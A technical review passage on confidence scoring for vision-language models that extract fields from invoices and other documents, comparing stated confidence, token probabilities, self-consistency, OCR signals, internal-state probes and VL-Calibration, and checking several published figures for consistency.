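### What the model's own output reveals

The cheapest method is to ask the model how confident it is. One request can return every field with a confidence from 0 to 100, and this works with any commercial model. But models often give wrong values high scores too. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Singapore bank OCBC, describes four errors in which a model stated at least 90 percent confidence. In one, the model mistook the print date in a page's footer for the issue date, with a stated confidence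 of 99.5 percent.

Token probabilities come from the model's calculations rather than its statements. They can still be close to 1 for a wrong value, because copying a number is easy even when it comes from the wrong line of an invoice. Software that forces the output into a fixed format can also inflate them. Suppose the model gives the digit 3 a probability of 0.3, the digit 8 a probability of 0.1 and words such as "illegible" a total of 0.6. If the format allows only digits, the software rescales the probabilities and records 0.75 for the 3. *Native Association* (2026), whose system reads the numbers on players' shirts, avoids this by running the finished output through the model again without the restriction, which adds about 10 percent to the generation time.

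Most fields consist of several tokens, so a developer has to combine their probabilities into one score. Suppose each digit of a ten-digit account number is one token, and the model gives the sixth digit a probability of 0.5 and the others close to 1. The lowest token probability and the product are both about 0.5. The geometric mean is about 0.93, which greatly understates the doubt about the sixth digit, and the first token's probability is close to 1 and doesn't reflect that doubt at all.

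*Can You Trust the Confidence?* (2026) tested seven vision-language models on ConfBench, a benchmark of artificially damaged invoices, and found that the first token's probability was consistently a better indicator of reliability than the mean token probability. On handwritten Bengali land records, however, Munim and colleagues found that the lowest token probability was a good indicator, while the first token's probability was sometimes close to useless.

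The difference probably comes from the fields. According to the ConfBench dataset card, *FCC Invoices Verified Augmented*, the benchmark contains 75 invoices for broadcast advertising, each in up to 18 versions with damage such as stains, folds or poor photocopying. Its fields include the names of agencies and advertisers. Once a model has written the first word of "American Media & Advocacy Group", the rest is almost determined, so most of the uncertainty is in the first token, whereas any digit of a plot number can be misread. The ConfBench result also concerns the mean and a margin-based score, so it does not show that using the first token would work better than using the lowest.

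Choosing between the lowest and the average token probability makes little difference for very short fields. *Native Association* found no material difference for shirt numbers of one or two tokens. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) avoids the choice by restricting answers to single-token options such as A or B, but an extraction step can't restrict an account number to one token. *MTRE* (2025) found that combining several tokens detected VLM errors better than using the first alone. The lowest probability is therefore the safer default for account numbers and amounts.

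Self-consistency finds only errors that vary from one sample to the next. Jin and colleagues ran two VLMs five times on each of three sets of documents, and the AUROC of the agreement between samples ranged from 0.544 to 0.728. In four of the six comparisons, it was lower than the AUROC of the model's stated confidence. They conclude that many extraction errors are systematic, so agreement often shows only that the model repeats the same answer.

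### Clues from the page and from other readers

OCR programs usually report a confidence for each word or line. *Confidence-Aware Document OCR Error Detection* (Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues, 2024) compared these scores with the correct text for six programs. On scanned forms, the expected calibration error was 0.03 or less for the three commercial programs, from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but 0.15 for EasyOCR and 0.23 for PaddleOCR. Newer versions may do better. The low errors are partly a result of high accuracy. Amazon's program read 96 percent of the text boxes on a set of receipts correctly, so it would have been perfectly calibrated even if it had given every box a confidence of 0.96.

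Image sharpness is easy to compute. A common method is to take the variance of the Laplacian, which responds to abrupt changes in brightness such as the edges of letters. A low value is a sign of blurred print, but a high value doesn't show that the characters are correct. The Xerox copies with substituted digits, for example, would have passed a sharpness check.

A value's position on the page can reveal errors unrelated to legibility. The OCBC system finds the label nearest to the value, such as "Invoice date", and measures the distance between them in multiples of the label's height, so the result doesn't depend on page size. It then finds the past pages whose text covers the most similar areas and checks where the same field appeared on them. A date in the footer gets a low score if issue dates usually appear near the top. The comparison with past pages helps least when a new supplier's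 layout resembles nothing in the archive.

Some fields obey rules that a program can check. An international bank account number contains two check digits, chosen so that the number, after some rearrangement, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. Changing any single digit breaks the rule. An invoice's total should equal the net amount plus tax, so a reading of 3,400 would fail if the page also showed 7,000 net and 1,400 tax. Such rules added little in the OCBC study, because the wrong values were well formed and the documents contained no identifiers with check digits. The rules would probably help more with payment details.

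A second model adds evidence to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first. This makes traditional OCR and VLMs a promising pair. Lee and colleagues found that several VLMs correct misspelled words that traditional OCR copies as printed, so a disagreement between traditional OCR and a VLM can expose a rewrite that two VLMs might both make. The Arabic manuscript experiment suggests that the second model should not see the first one's answer.

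### Two readings of one document

*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) combines most of these signals in a system called ExtractConf. GPT-4o reads each document twice, with prompts designed to produce different mistakes. Under the "Hunter" prompt, the model looks for the value of each field on a list. This pushes it to fill every field, so it tends to invent values for missing ones. Under the "Mapper" prompt, the model reports which values stand out in the document, so it tends to overlook inconspicuous ones.

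Suppose an invoice has no purchase order number. Hunter may return a nearby customer number, while Mapper returns nothing. This disagreement lowers the score. Running the Hunter prompt five times might have produced the same customer number each time.

ExtractConf takes 40 measurements for each field. They cover the token probabilities of both readings, the match between the extracted value and the text from Amazon's OCR program, the agreement between Hunter and Mapper, the location and sharpness of the print, and the type of field. A classifier made of many small decision trees combines them into one score. Kumar trained the classifier on 1,072 fields from DocILE, a collection of real business invoices, and tested it on 267 others. GPT-4o had got 26.6 percent of the test fields wrong.

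The table includes the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which Kumar uses to judge how well a score works for choosing which fields to send for review. AURC is the average error rate among accepted fields as the threshold moves from accepting almost nothing to accepting everything, so a lower value is better.

| Signals | AUROC | AURC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.692 | 0.146 | 0.163 |
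| Mean logprob | 0.705 | 0.145 | 0.245 |
| Self-consistency, five samples | 0.744 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Trained: location and local image quality | 0.814 | 0.103 | 0.258 |
| Trained: agreement of Hunter and Mapper | 0.828 | 0.102 | 0.207 |
| Trained: token probabilities | 0.880 | 0.076 | 0.180 |
| Trained: OCR signals | 0.896 | 0.079 | 0.197 |
| Trained: everything except Mapper | 0.911 | 0.065 | 0.184 |
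| Trained: all 40 measurements | 0.928 | 0.043 | 0.199 |
| All 40, recalibrated | 0.928 | 0.042 | 0.048 |

Most of the improvement comes from training on labelled fields. Replacing the mean logprob with a classifier that uses 14 statistics of the token probabilities raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.880, almost four-fifths of the way to the full system's 0.928. Some of that gain may come from the field type, which every trained version also received, because some types of field are wrong more often than others. Even so, the token probabilities contained far more information than their mean.

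Two of the figures for the full system can't be right. Kumar reports 99.1 percent accuracy when the system accepts the 80 percent of fields it is most confident about. But only 73.4 percent of the test fields were correct, so a perfect ranking would reach about 92 percent. The AURC of 0.043 is also impossible under the usual definition. With 26.6 percent of fields wrong, a perfect ranking has an AURC of about 0.039, and the ranking mistakes implied by an AUROC of 0.928 add at least 0.014, which brings the minimum to about 0.053. The AUROC may still be sound, but the paper's claim that ExtractConf cuts risk by 70 percent compared with the mean logprob depends on the impossible AURC.

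### Does the document cause the errors?

Kumar concludes that extraction errors are "document-caused, not model-caused". On this account, a capable model copies unreadable or badly recognized text with high confidence, so OCR confidence measures the cause of the error and token probabilities are unrelated to it. If this were true, a company could concentrate on better scans and mostly ignore the model's own signals.

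The main evidence is that OCR signals alone had a higher AUROC than token probabilities alone, 0.896 against 0.880. But the test set had only about 71 wrong fields, which gives each figure a standard error of roughly 0.02, so the gap of 0.016 could easily be due to chance. On AURC, the paper's own measure for deciding what to review, the OCR signals did slightly worse, at 0.079 against 0.076. Token probabilities must also be related to the errors, since a classifier using them alone reached an AUROC of 0.880.

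The label "OCR signals" is also misleading. The two most influential measurements in ExtractConf record how closely the OCR text near the value matches what GPT-4o extracted. The match gets worse when the page is illegible, but also when the model invents a value on a clear page. The fourth most influential measurement is the sharpness of the print that Mapper used, so legibility seems to matter. But Kumar designed Mapper to catch the Hunter prompt's tendency to fill empty slots, which is a fault of the model.

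All four errors that Jin and colleagues illustrate involve legible text. Besides the footer date, a model named the company making a payment instead of the customer billed, added a radio station's call sign to a supplier's name, and gave an employee as the supplier. These cases were chosen as illustrations, so they do not show how common such errors are, but they do show that a model can extract the wrong value from a readable page. An agent acting on any of these four values would have an input error that a sharper scan would not have prevented.

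### Perception, layout and validation at a bank

The OCBC study is larger than Kumar's and uses three collections: DocILE, synthetic invoices from FATURA, and advertising order forms from VRDU. Jin and colleagues tested two VLMs, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. On DocILE, each model produced more than 5,000 field values, of which 52 to 54 percent were correct.

They group 34 measurements into three channels:

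- **Perception** covers whether the model read the value correctly. It includes image quality, the match with OCR text, the share of easily confused characters such as 0 and O, and the model's stated confidence.
- **Layout** covers whether the value appears where that field usually does, and how many similar pages the archive holds.
- **Validation** covers format rules, checksums, sums, and whether the other VLM returned the same value.

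A classifier combines the channels into one probability. A second step sets the probability threshold for approving a field without review, which banks call straight-through processing. It uses labelled examples to search for a threshold at which the error rate among approved fields is very unlikely to exceed a chosen target. This works only if new documents resemble the labelled ones.

Paired figures in the table are for Qwen and Gemini. The last four rows use both models. When the two disagree, the system keeps the value with the higher score.

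| | DocILE | FATURA | VRDU |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, self-consistency | 0.728 / 0.660 | 0.605 / 0.544 | 0.629 / 0.560 |
| AUROC, verbalized confidence | 0.736 / 0.702 | 0.614 / 0.597 | 0.597 / 0.550 |
| AUROC, three channels | 0.911 / 0.908 | 0.990 / 0.996 | 0.921 / 0.934 |
| AUROC, both models | 0.915 | 0.997 | 0.928 |
| Fields approved at a 5% error target | 28.1% | 68.4% | 41.3% |
| Fields approved at a 10% error target | 49.4% | 72.3% | 70.8% |
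| Fields approved at a 20% error target | 66.5% | 81.6% | 83.8% |

The combined score performs much better than stated confidence or self-consistency alone, which let the system approve between 0.1 and 7 percent of fields at the 10 percent target. The near-perfect results on FATURA are probably partly due to its clean, repetitive templates, so the DocILE results better indicate performance on real invoices.

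Layout accounted for 49 percent of the influence on the combined score and perception for 39 percent. The most influential measurement was the number of similar past pages, which reflects how familiar the template is, not the value itself. A company that receives the same forms every week should therefore expect better results than one that keeps receiving forms from new suppliers.

Knowing why a score is low can also help a reviewer decide what to check. The reviewer can look for another candidate on the page if the value is in an unusual position, or check the characters if the value doesn't match the OCR text.

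A related approach returns a set of possible answers instead of a score. Rombach and Mehdiyev (2026) tested it on receipts with a permitted error rate of 2 percent. The sets contained the right answer 98.3 percent of the time, and 70 percent of predictions were high-confidence single answers.

### What a 10 percent error target means for payments

If the target is at most 10 percent errors among approved fields, the OCBC system would approve 494 of every 1,000 DocILE fields without review, and up to 49 of those could be wrong. At a 5 percent target, it would approve 281, and up to 14 could be wrong.

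Suppose a payment depends on the supplier, amount and account number, and the system has approved all three, but each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is 27 percent if the errors are independent, and between 10 and 30 percent however they are related. Some errors would be harmless, such as a misspelled supplier name, but a company could not accept a 10 percent error rate for account numbers. Jin and colleagues call a single wrongly approved amount or account number a critical error, and the strictest target they report is 5 percent.

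If a company wanted at most one payment in 1,000 to contain a wrong field, each of the three fields could be wrong in only about one payment in 3,000, unless errors tend to occur in the same payments. Even if reviewers found no errors, they would have to check about 9,000 approved fields to be 95 percent confident that the rate was that low. The target also counts a misread invoice for $90 as much as one for $90,000.

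A score with a 10 percent target is still useful for less risky work. A company could use it to fill in a draft that a clerk will read anyway, or to decide which fields the clerk should check first.

### Why results on stated confidence differ

Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.74 in the OCBC study and 0.69 in Kumar's. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) reports a higher AUROC of 0.845 for Claude Sonnet 5 on receipts. An AUROC of 0.845 is good enough to be a useful signal, while 0.55 is barely better than chance.

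The choice of model probably explains part of the gap. *Can You Trust the Confidence?* found that more capable models gave better confidence scores within the Claude family, but that parameter count was a poor predictor of score quality across families. Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite are both relatively small or inexpensive models.

The form of the input may also matter. Gurram gave the model the receipt's text, so it did not have to read an image. On ConfBench, the confidence scores were most accurate when the models received both the image and OCR text. Neither study isolates the cause of the gap, because the documents and the grading of answers also differed.

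The trustworthiness of a single method's scores can also vary with the task and language. *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (2026) found scores most trustworthy when a model looked up a value or gave a structured answer, and least trustworthy when it wrote a free description. One method asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability it gives to "True" as the score. This method's AUROC was lower on Chinese material than on English for four of the five models, but the averages over all models did not show the drop. A published AUROC is therefore a weak basis for trusting stated confidence in a new setting, and a company needs to test its own model on its own documents.

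### Good order, wrong percentages

A score can rank the fields of a new document type well even when its percentages are wrong. Kumar applied ExtractConf, trained on invoices, to 828 fields from receipts without retraining. The AUROC was 0.858, lower than on invoices but still good. The ECE was 0.237, so on average the scores were about 24 percentage points away from the actual accuracy.

A change in overall accuracy alone can cause this. GPT-4o got 73.4 percent of the values right on the invoices and 88.6 percent on the receipts, so the odds that a value is right, before looking at any signals, are about 2.8 to 1 on invoices and 7.8 to 1 on receipts. Suppose a set of signals correctly gives an invoice value a score of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1. The signals have multiplied the starting odds by about 1.45. If they are equally informative on receipts, they raise the odds there to about 11 to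 1, a score of 0.92. In the same way, a score of 0.50 on invoices becomes 0.74 on receipts. The scores change, but the fields stay in the same order.

Recalibration learns this kind of correction from labelled examples. A simple formula fitted to receipts reduced ExtractConf's ECE from 0.237 to 0.025 and barely changed its AUROC, which went from 0.858 to 0.854. *Can You Trust the Confidence?* likewise found that correcting each model's scores did not affect measures that depend on their order. The new document type accounts for only part of ExtractConf's miscalibration, since its ECE was already 0.199 on invoices, where recalibration reduced it to between 0.03 and 0.05.

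Kumar suggests that about 165 labelled fields are enough to recalibrate for a new document type, but seems to confuse the number of fields used for testing with the number used for fitting. The test split the 828 receipt fields into five parts of about 165 and corrected each part with a formula fitted to the other four, so each formula used about 660 labelled fields. Fewer than 660 may well be enough, but this experiment does not show it.

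Recalibration can't help if the signals no longer distinguish right values from wrong ones. Suppose a company's old invoices were scanned and its new ones arrive as digital files. Sharpness may have separated right from wrong values on the scans, but every digital page is sharp. The company would then need to retrain the classifier, because adjusting the final percentage can't make right values score higher than wrong ones.

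### Reading the model's internal states

A model's internal activity may contain signs of uncertainty that do not appear in its output. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict from this activity whether an answer is right. Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, trained probes on two open VLMs that answered questions about text in images and videos. In their best design, each layer of the VLM has its own probe, and the five most accurate probes vote on whether the model should answer or abstain.

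They measured how often the model made this decision correctly, by answering when its answer was right and abstaining when it would have been wrong. The table gives averages over four sets of questions.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.604 | 0.455 |
| Token probability | 0.669 | 0.660 |
| Self-consistency | 0.646 | 0.714 |
| A VLM trained to judge answers | 0.722 | 0.667 |
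| Probes of internal states | 0.750 | 0.727 |

On three of the four sets, probes worked best in the middle layers, and the signal weakened towards the output. This fits the idea that later processing makes some of the model's uncertainty harder to detect. However, the probes' advantage over simpler methods is modest and almost disappears for Gemma.

The probes also did poorly on new material. When Yao and colleagues trained Qwen's probes on questions about charts, maps and web pages and tested them on the other three sets, the probes made the right decision 54 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for self-consistency. Probes trained on a large and varied OCR benchmark transferred better, at 67 percent compared with 63 percent for self-consistency. With Gemma, self-consistency still made the right decision more often than the probes with varied training.

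Yao and colleagues also hid or blurred text and found that the probes still made good decisions. This is weaker evidence that the probes had learned to detect uncertainty in general, because if most answers about hidden text are wrong, a probe that abstains more often will do well.

*VERDICT* (P M, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) checks values extracted by Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model whose internal states are unavailable. A small open vision-language model searches the page for each value and marks its location, while a classifier reads the small model's internal states. The system reports the probability that the value is right and the probability that the marked location is right. These can differ because a correct total may appear in several places and the system may mark the wrong one.

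On document types used in training, scores based on statistics of the small model's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.730 for values and 0.681 for locations. Adding the model's internal states and image features raised these to 0.914 and 0.906. The value score worked just as well when the small model had marked the wrong location. Scores were less reliable when similar fields, such as two dates or two amounts, were close together, and the OCBC examples involve mix-ups between such fields.

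The small model became much better at finding locations after further training, but the value scores still transferred badly to unfamiliar document types. With all signals combined, their AUROC fell from 0.940 on familiar types to 0.783 on one unfamiliar form and 0.611 on another. On the harder form, 82 percent of the values scored at 0.90 or above were correct, compared with 77 percent of all values.

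The same form produced the best-looking result in the study. Before further training, the small model marked the right location for only 2 percent of the form's fields. The system correctly gave nearly every location a low score, and so achieved an AUROC of 0.980 and an ECE of 0.006. At a threshold of 0.50, it accepted 1 percent of the fields and sent the rest to a person, so a company that looked only at AUROC and ECE would have chosen a system that left almost all the work to people.

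P M and colleagues found that the internal states on new forms still contained information that distinguished right locations from wrong ones. A simple model trained on labels from those forms could tell them apart, but the pattern learned from the old documents no longer applied. Training the classifier further on about 120 labelled fields raised the AUROC for locations from 0.641 to 0.905 on the harder form and from 0.675 to 0.829 on the other.

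Without new labels, simpler signals worked better on the harder unfamiliar form. P M and colleagues also built a version with no VLM, which finds each value by text search and scores it from nine measurements, such as how closely the text matches and how often it occurs on the page. This version did worse than the full system on familiar documents. On the harder unfamiliar form, at a threshold of 0.50, it accepted 87 percent of values, compared with 74 percent for the full system, and 85 percent of the values it accepted were right, compared with 82 percent.

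## Can one model report its confidence in reading and in reasoning separately?

A vision-language model (VLM) can learn to state one confidence for what it saw and another for how it reasoned. VL-Calibration, a method for training this, made the model's overall confidence much better calibrated. But splitting the score changed almost nothing until the developers added a training signal about the image. The published tests also do not show that the two scores respond to different kinds of error.

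### Why a single network makes this harder

In a pipeline with a separate OCR program, reading finishes before reasoning starts. The program records "3,400" and a confidence score before the agent looks up the approval limit, so the limit can't influence the score.

A VLM processes the page and the question together, so the question can influence its confidence score. The expectations that can make it replace an unusual word without flagging the change can also make it confident in the replacement.

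Without special training, a model's stated confidence may hardly respond to the image. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B on a hundred food photographs, darkened in stages. Accuracy fell from 99 percent to 22 percent, slightly worse than guessing among the four options, but average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. Token probability detected errors better than stated confidence in most conditions, although many of those comparisons rest on fewer than ten wrong answers. On the darkest photographs, which produced 78 wrong answers, stated confidence did better, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.62 for token probability.

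Training a visual score is difficult because datasets of visual questions come with correct answers, but seldom with a correct description of everything the model needed to see. A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model misread the image or reasoned badly. Xiao and colleagues estimate that using Gemini 3 Pro to judge every description would cost $43,200 per training run, at three cents a judgement, so they built a cheaper substitute.

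### How VL-Calibration works

The model first describes what it sees, then reasons from the description and answers the question. At the end it gives two scores from 0 to 10, one for vision and one for reasoning. Dividing them by ten gives v and r, and their harmonic mean is the overall confidence:

overall confidence = 2vr / (v + r)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower score. Scores of 0.2 and 1 give 0.33, while their ordinary average is 0.6.

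During training, the model attempts each question eight times and earns a reward for each attempt. A correct answer earns one point. The reward then falls by twice the squared gap between the overall confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and by 0.4 times the squared gap between the visual score and an estimate of visual certainty. A program computes this estimate in three steps:

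1. It hides a random 80 percent of the image and measures how far the model's probabilities for the words of its own description change. This measure is the KL divergence, D. A large value means that the description depended on the image.
2. It measures the average entropy, H, of the model's word choices with the whole image in view. A low value means that the model saw few alternatives.
3. It computes log D − log H and rescales the result against the other attempts in the same training batch, which gives a number between 0 and 1.

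When an attempt does worse than the others, the method also adjusts the training penalty on each word of its description, raising it by up to 10 percent for words with low visual certainty and lowering it by up to 10 percent for words with high visual certainty.

The estimate measures whether the model relied on the image and had a clear preference, not whether it was right. Suppose a smudged 8 looks to the model like a clear 3. Hiding most of the page would greatly change the probability of the 3, and the model's prediction would have low entropy, so the estimate would be high even though the reading was wrong. The method is better suited to catching words the model guessed from context, because hiding the image barely changes those guesses. Xiao and colleagues tested the estimate on 1,500 image descriptions that Gemini 3 Pro judged correct or incorrect, and it separated the two groups with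 an AUROC of 0.746.

The rescaling in the third step also keeps the average target near 0.5, regardless of how accurate the model's perception is. The model therefore learns whether a description is more or less certain than others in the batch, not how often such descriptions are correct.

### What improved, and which part of the training did it

Xiao and colleagues tested the method on thirteen sets of visual questions, mostly about mathematics, diagrams and science. The average ECE of Qwen3-VL-4B fell from 0.421 to 0.098. Some of this fall comes from the rise in accuracy from 52 to 73 percent, because an overconfident model becomes better calibrated if it is right more often. A fairer comparison is with RLCR, the best single-confidence method they tested, which reached 70 percent accuracy and an ECE of 0.167. RLCR rewards correct answers and penalizes the squared gap between one stated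 confidence and the outcome.

The table shows the results as they added each part of the method.

| Training of Qwen3-VL-4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.516 | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| One score (RLCR) | 0.704 | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Two scores, no separate visual target | 0.701 | 0.682 | 0.164 |
| Two scores, target from entropy only | 0.688 | 0.723 | 0.119 |
| Two scores, target from masking only | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.124 |
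| Two scores, target from both | 0.715 | 0.751 | 0.121 |
| The same, with adjusted word penalties | 0.727 | 0.763 | 0.098 |

Reporting two scores without a separate visual target lowered ECE only from 0.167 to 0.164, and AUROC became slightly worse. This is to be expected from the reward. If training checks only the harmonic mean, scores of 0.9 and 0.9 earn almost the same reward as 0.82 and 1, or 1 and 0.82, so there is no signal for which score to lower when the model is uncertain about the visual input.

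The improvement in calibration came from the visual target and did not require the masking measure. Entropy alone lowered ECE to 0.119, and combining it with masking gave 0.121. The combination did improve AUROC, from 0.723 to 0.751.

The table doesn't include a single confidence score trained with the same visual target, so the gain could come mostly from the richer training signal rather than from reporting two scores.

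A company that uses a commercial model usually can't add this kind of training. It can ask for two scores in the prompt, but the ablation (the test of each part of the method) gives little reason to expect that to help much. Even a model trained to calibrate its overall confidence gained almost nothing from only splitting that confidence into two scores.

### Why the scores are not probabilities

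Suppose the model gives 0.9 for vision and 0.9 for reasoning. If the first were the probability that the description is right, and the second the probability that the answer is right given a correct description, the chance that both are right would be their product, 0.81, while their harmonic mean is 0.9.

Right answers based on wrong descriptions could add the missing 0.09 only if the model were right in 90 percent of the cases where the description is wrong, since those make up 10 percent of all cases. That is also its success rate with a correct description, so misreading the image would do no harm. This is implausible for an invoice total that determines whether a manager must approve a payment. If the overall figure of 0.9 is calibrated, at least one of the two scores must mean something else.

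The harmonic mean of two scores between 0 and 1 is never lower than their product, and the two can rank cases differently. Scores of 1 and 0.5 have a product of 0.50 and a harmonic mean of 0.67. Scores of 0.7 and 0.7 have a lower product, 0.49, but a higher harmonic mean, 0.70.

Xiao and colleagues chose the harmonic mean partly because it worked best in training, with a lower ECE than the geometric mean (0.107), the minimum of the two scores (0.121) or the arithmetic mean (0.145). They did not report testing the product. The published ECE describes only the combined score, so an agent that used the visual score as the probability of a correct reading would be relying on an uncalibrated number. A developer would first have to check many descriptions against their images and rescale the visual score to match how often the descriptions were correct.

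### Tests that remove or change the image

Xiao and colleagues tested whether the model detects missing visual information by removing the diagrams from a set of mathematics problems but keeping the text. The table gives the average confidence.

| Model | With the diagram | Without it | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, no calibration training | 0.926 | 0.698 | 0.228 |
| RLCR, one score | 0.937 | 0.532 | 0.405 |
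| VL-Calibration | 0.834 | 0.218 | 0.616 |

VL-Calibration responds more strongly to a missing image. But the test gives only one confidence figure for each model, so it does not show whether the visual score fell more than the reasoning score. A missing page is also much easier to notice than a misread digit.

Another weakness of removing the image is that the test mainly reveals a model's default answer. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) show this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, using 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. A medical language model that received only the questions scored 55.3 percent, higher than two of the five VLMs that received the images. On a subset where the finding in question was always present, it scored 91.8 percent because it nearly always answered yes. When the researchers replaced the X-ray with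 noise or a photograph of a cat, the three VLMs that normally used the image answered no whenever they answered a question about a finding.

Their main test instead replaced the X-ray with another patient's, for which the opposite answer was correct. The same three VLMs changed only 48 to 54 percent of their correct answers. An equivalent test for invoices would print a different total on the same page and check whether the agent's decision changes accordingly. If 95 percent of a company's invoices need no approval, an agent that never reads the total can be right 95 percent of the time.

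Lotfinia and colleagues also covered the region of each X-ray that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. Qwen3-VL-32B had given an average probability of 82 percent to the correct answers that changed when the region was covered, and 94 percent to those that did not. The other two VLMs showed smaller gaps in the same direction. High confidence therefore did not indicate that an answer depended on the marked region. The models may still have used the image, because other parts of an X-ray can also reveal a finding. When the region was covered, two radiologists changed only 13 percent and 38 percent of their correct answers.

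### Does the score respond to what the model wrote?

An agent that works with documents acts on the value the model wrote down, so a useful reading-confidence score should be lower when that value is wrong. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this holds for VL-Calibration.

In one test, the model gave its confidence again after its description of an image was replaced with a different one and everything else was kept the same. On four sets of mathematics problems, the calibrated 4-billion-parameter model's confidence was nearly unchanged in 82 to 90 percent of comparisons, against about 40 percent for the same model without calibration training. Replacing the reasoning had more effect, and the calibrated model's confidence was then nearly unchanged in only 34 to 48 percent of comparisons.

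"Nearly unchanged" means a divergence of at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the visual and reasoning scores. The average doesn't show which score changed, but neither divergence can have exceeded 0.2. Some of the replacement descriptions may also have been as good as the originals, in which case the score should not have changed.

A second experiment avoids that problem by comparing correct text with text containing one planted error, such as a wrong count or colour in the description. The 4-billion-parameter model's confidence was on average only 0.053 higher for the correct text, across errors in descriptions, reasoning and answers. Errors in the description had the least effect. Other models wrote the texts, so unfamiliar wording may partly explain the weak response.

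In a third experiment, the model gave its confidence after the researchers hid the description, reasoning and answer it had written. Average confidence rose slightly, by 0.012 for the smaller VL-Calibration model and 0.018 for the larger one. For the models without calibration training, it fell by 0.043 and 0.079.

On the same ten benchmarks, the smaller VL-Calibration model had an ECE of 0.116 and an AUROC of 0.764. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model can achieve good calibration by learning how often it succeeds on questions of a given difficulty, without checking its work on the particular question. This fits both sets of results, because signs of difficulty in the question and image can help separate right answers from wrong ones even if the score barely depends on what the model wrote. An invoice agent might use such a score to identify difficult pages, but could not use it to tell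 whether it had read "3,400" correctly on one of them.

### More reasoning can raise confidence without a better look

Token probabilities have a related weakness when a model reasons before answering. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) compared models that answered directly with models that reasoned step by step. The table shows the prediction rejection ratio for Qwen3-VL-8B on recognizing pet breeds and on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems. The ratio is 1 if a confidence score ranks every right answer above every wrong one, and about 0 if it ranks them at random.

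| Score | Pets, direct | Pets, with reasoning | MathVista, direct | MathVista, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.432 | 0.219 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if the answer is correct | 0.709 | 0.314 | 0.473 | 0.557 |
| Self-consistency over ten samples | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.345 | 0.684 |

On MathVista, reasoning raised accuracy from 64 to 70 percent but halved the usefulness of token probability as a measure of confidence. Welch and colleagues attribute the loss to the reasoning text. If the model has already written that the answer is 3, it will give a high probability to writing 3 again, whether or not the image supports it.

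An experiment on questions that need outside knowledge supports this explanation. The researchers hid every mention of the final answer in the reasoning and recalculated the probability of the same answer. The rejection ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 for direct answers. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210.

An invoice agent could have the same problem. It might misread the total, write "3,400 is below the limit", and then return 3,400 with a probability near 1. A developer with access to token probabilities could instead record the probability when the model first writes the figure, before reasoning about it.

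Welch and colleagues recommend self-consistency because it generally held up or improved with reasoning, but it fell from 0.525 to 0.264 on pet recognition. Since that task is almost purely perceptual, it is probably a better guide to reading a smudged digit than the mathematics problems are. Reasoning for longer does not add detail to a blurred image. *ThinkWise* (2026) argues that a model's uncertainty about the image, as well as the difficulty of the task, should determine how long it reasons.

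### Two sources of doubt in one score

Two measurements can also be useful if a program merges them instead of reporting them separately. Zhang and Carlone (2026), in *FUSE*, start with an estimate of how ambiguous the image and question are, based on the numerical representations from the model's image and text encoders. They then sample fifty answers and measure how widely the meanings vary. The two estimates form a weighted average:

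combined doubt = (w₁ × doubt from the input + w₂ × doubt from the answers) / (w₁ + w₂)

Each weight is larger if the corresponding estimate is more precise. The final score adds a margin for the uncertainty that remains.

With LLaVA-1.5-13B, FUSE had AUROCs of 0.883, 0.761 and 0.796 on three sets of image questions. The best competing method, which uses the variation among sampled answers and their token probabilities, had 0.862, 0.750 and 0.773. These small but consistent gains show that a single score can work well for deciding which answers to accept.

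FUSE merges two uncertainty estimates, which Zhang and Carlone call aleatoric and epistemic, but even before the merge they do not separate reading from reasoning. A smudged digit could raise both by making the input look ambiguous and the sampled answers vary. *CoMet* (2026) instead separates how many answers a question allows from how many remain plausible given the image. A system can therefore produce two uncertainty estimates that do not distinguish misreading the page from misapplying a rule.

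### Separating the steps during training

*PDCR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) separates perception from reasoning in the text a model writes, but it does this to improve the model's answers, not to report confidence. The method calculates how much more probable each step is when the model is given the real image instead of a blank one. A standard clustering rule then divides the steps into perception, where the difference is large, and reasoning, where it is small.

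The method rewards a step for making the correct answer more probable, and compares it only with steps of the same kind. Otherwise, reasoning steps would dominate the comparison, because only about 31 percent of steps in a labelled sample were perception steps.

The automatic division matched those labels 76.2 percent of the time. Since about 69 percent of the steps were reasoning, labeling every step as reasoning would have matched almost as often. The division also improved accuracy only slightly. With a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 52.9 percent with the division, 52.3 percent with a random one and 52.2 percent with none. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 45.2, 44.1 and 44.4 percent. Perception and reasoning thus seem partly separable in a single model's output, but the boundary is too rough to support a reliable confidence score for each.

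### What would show that the scores measure different things

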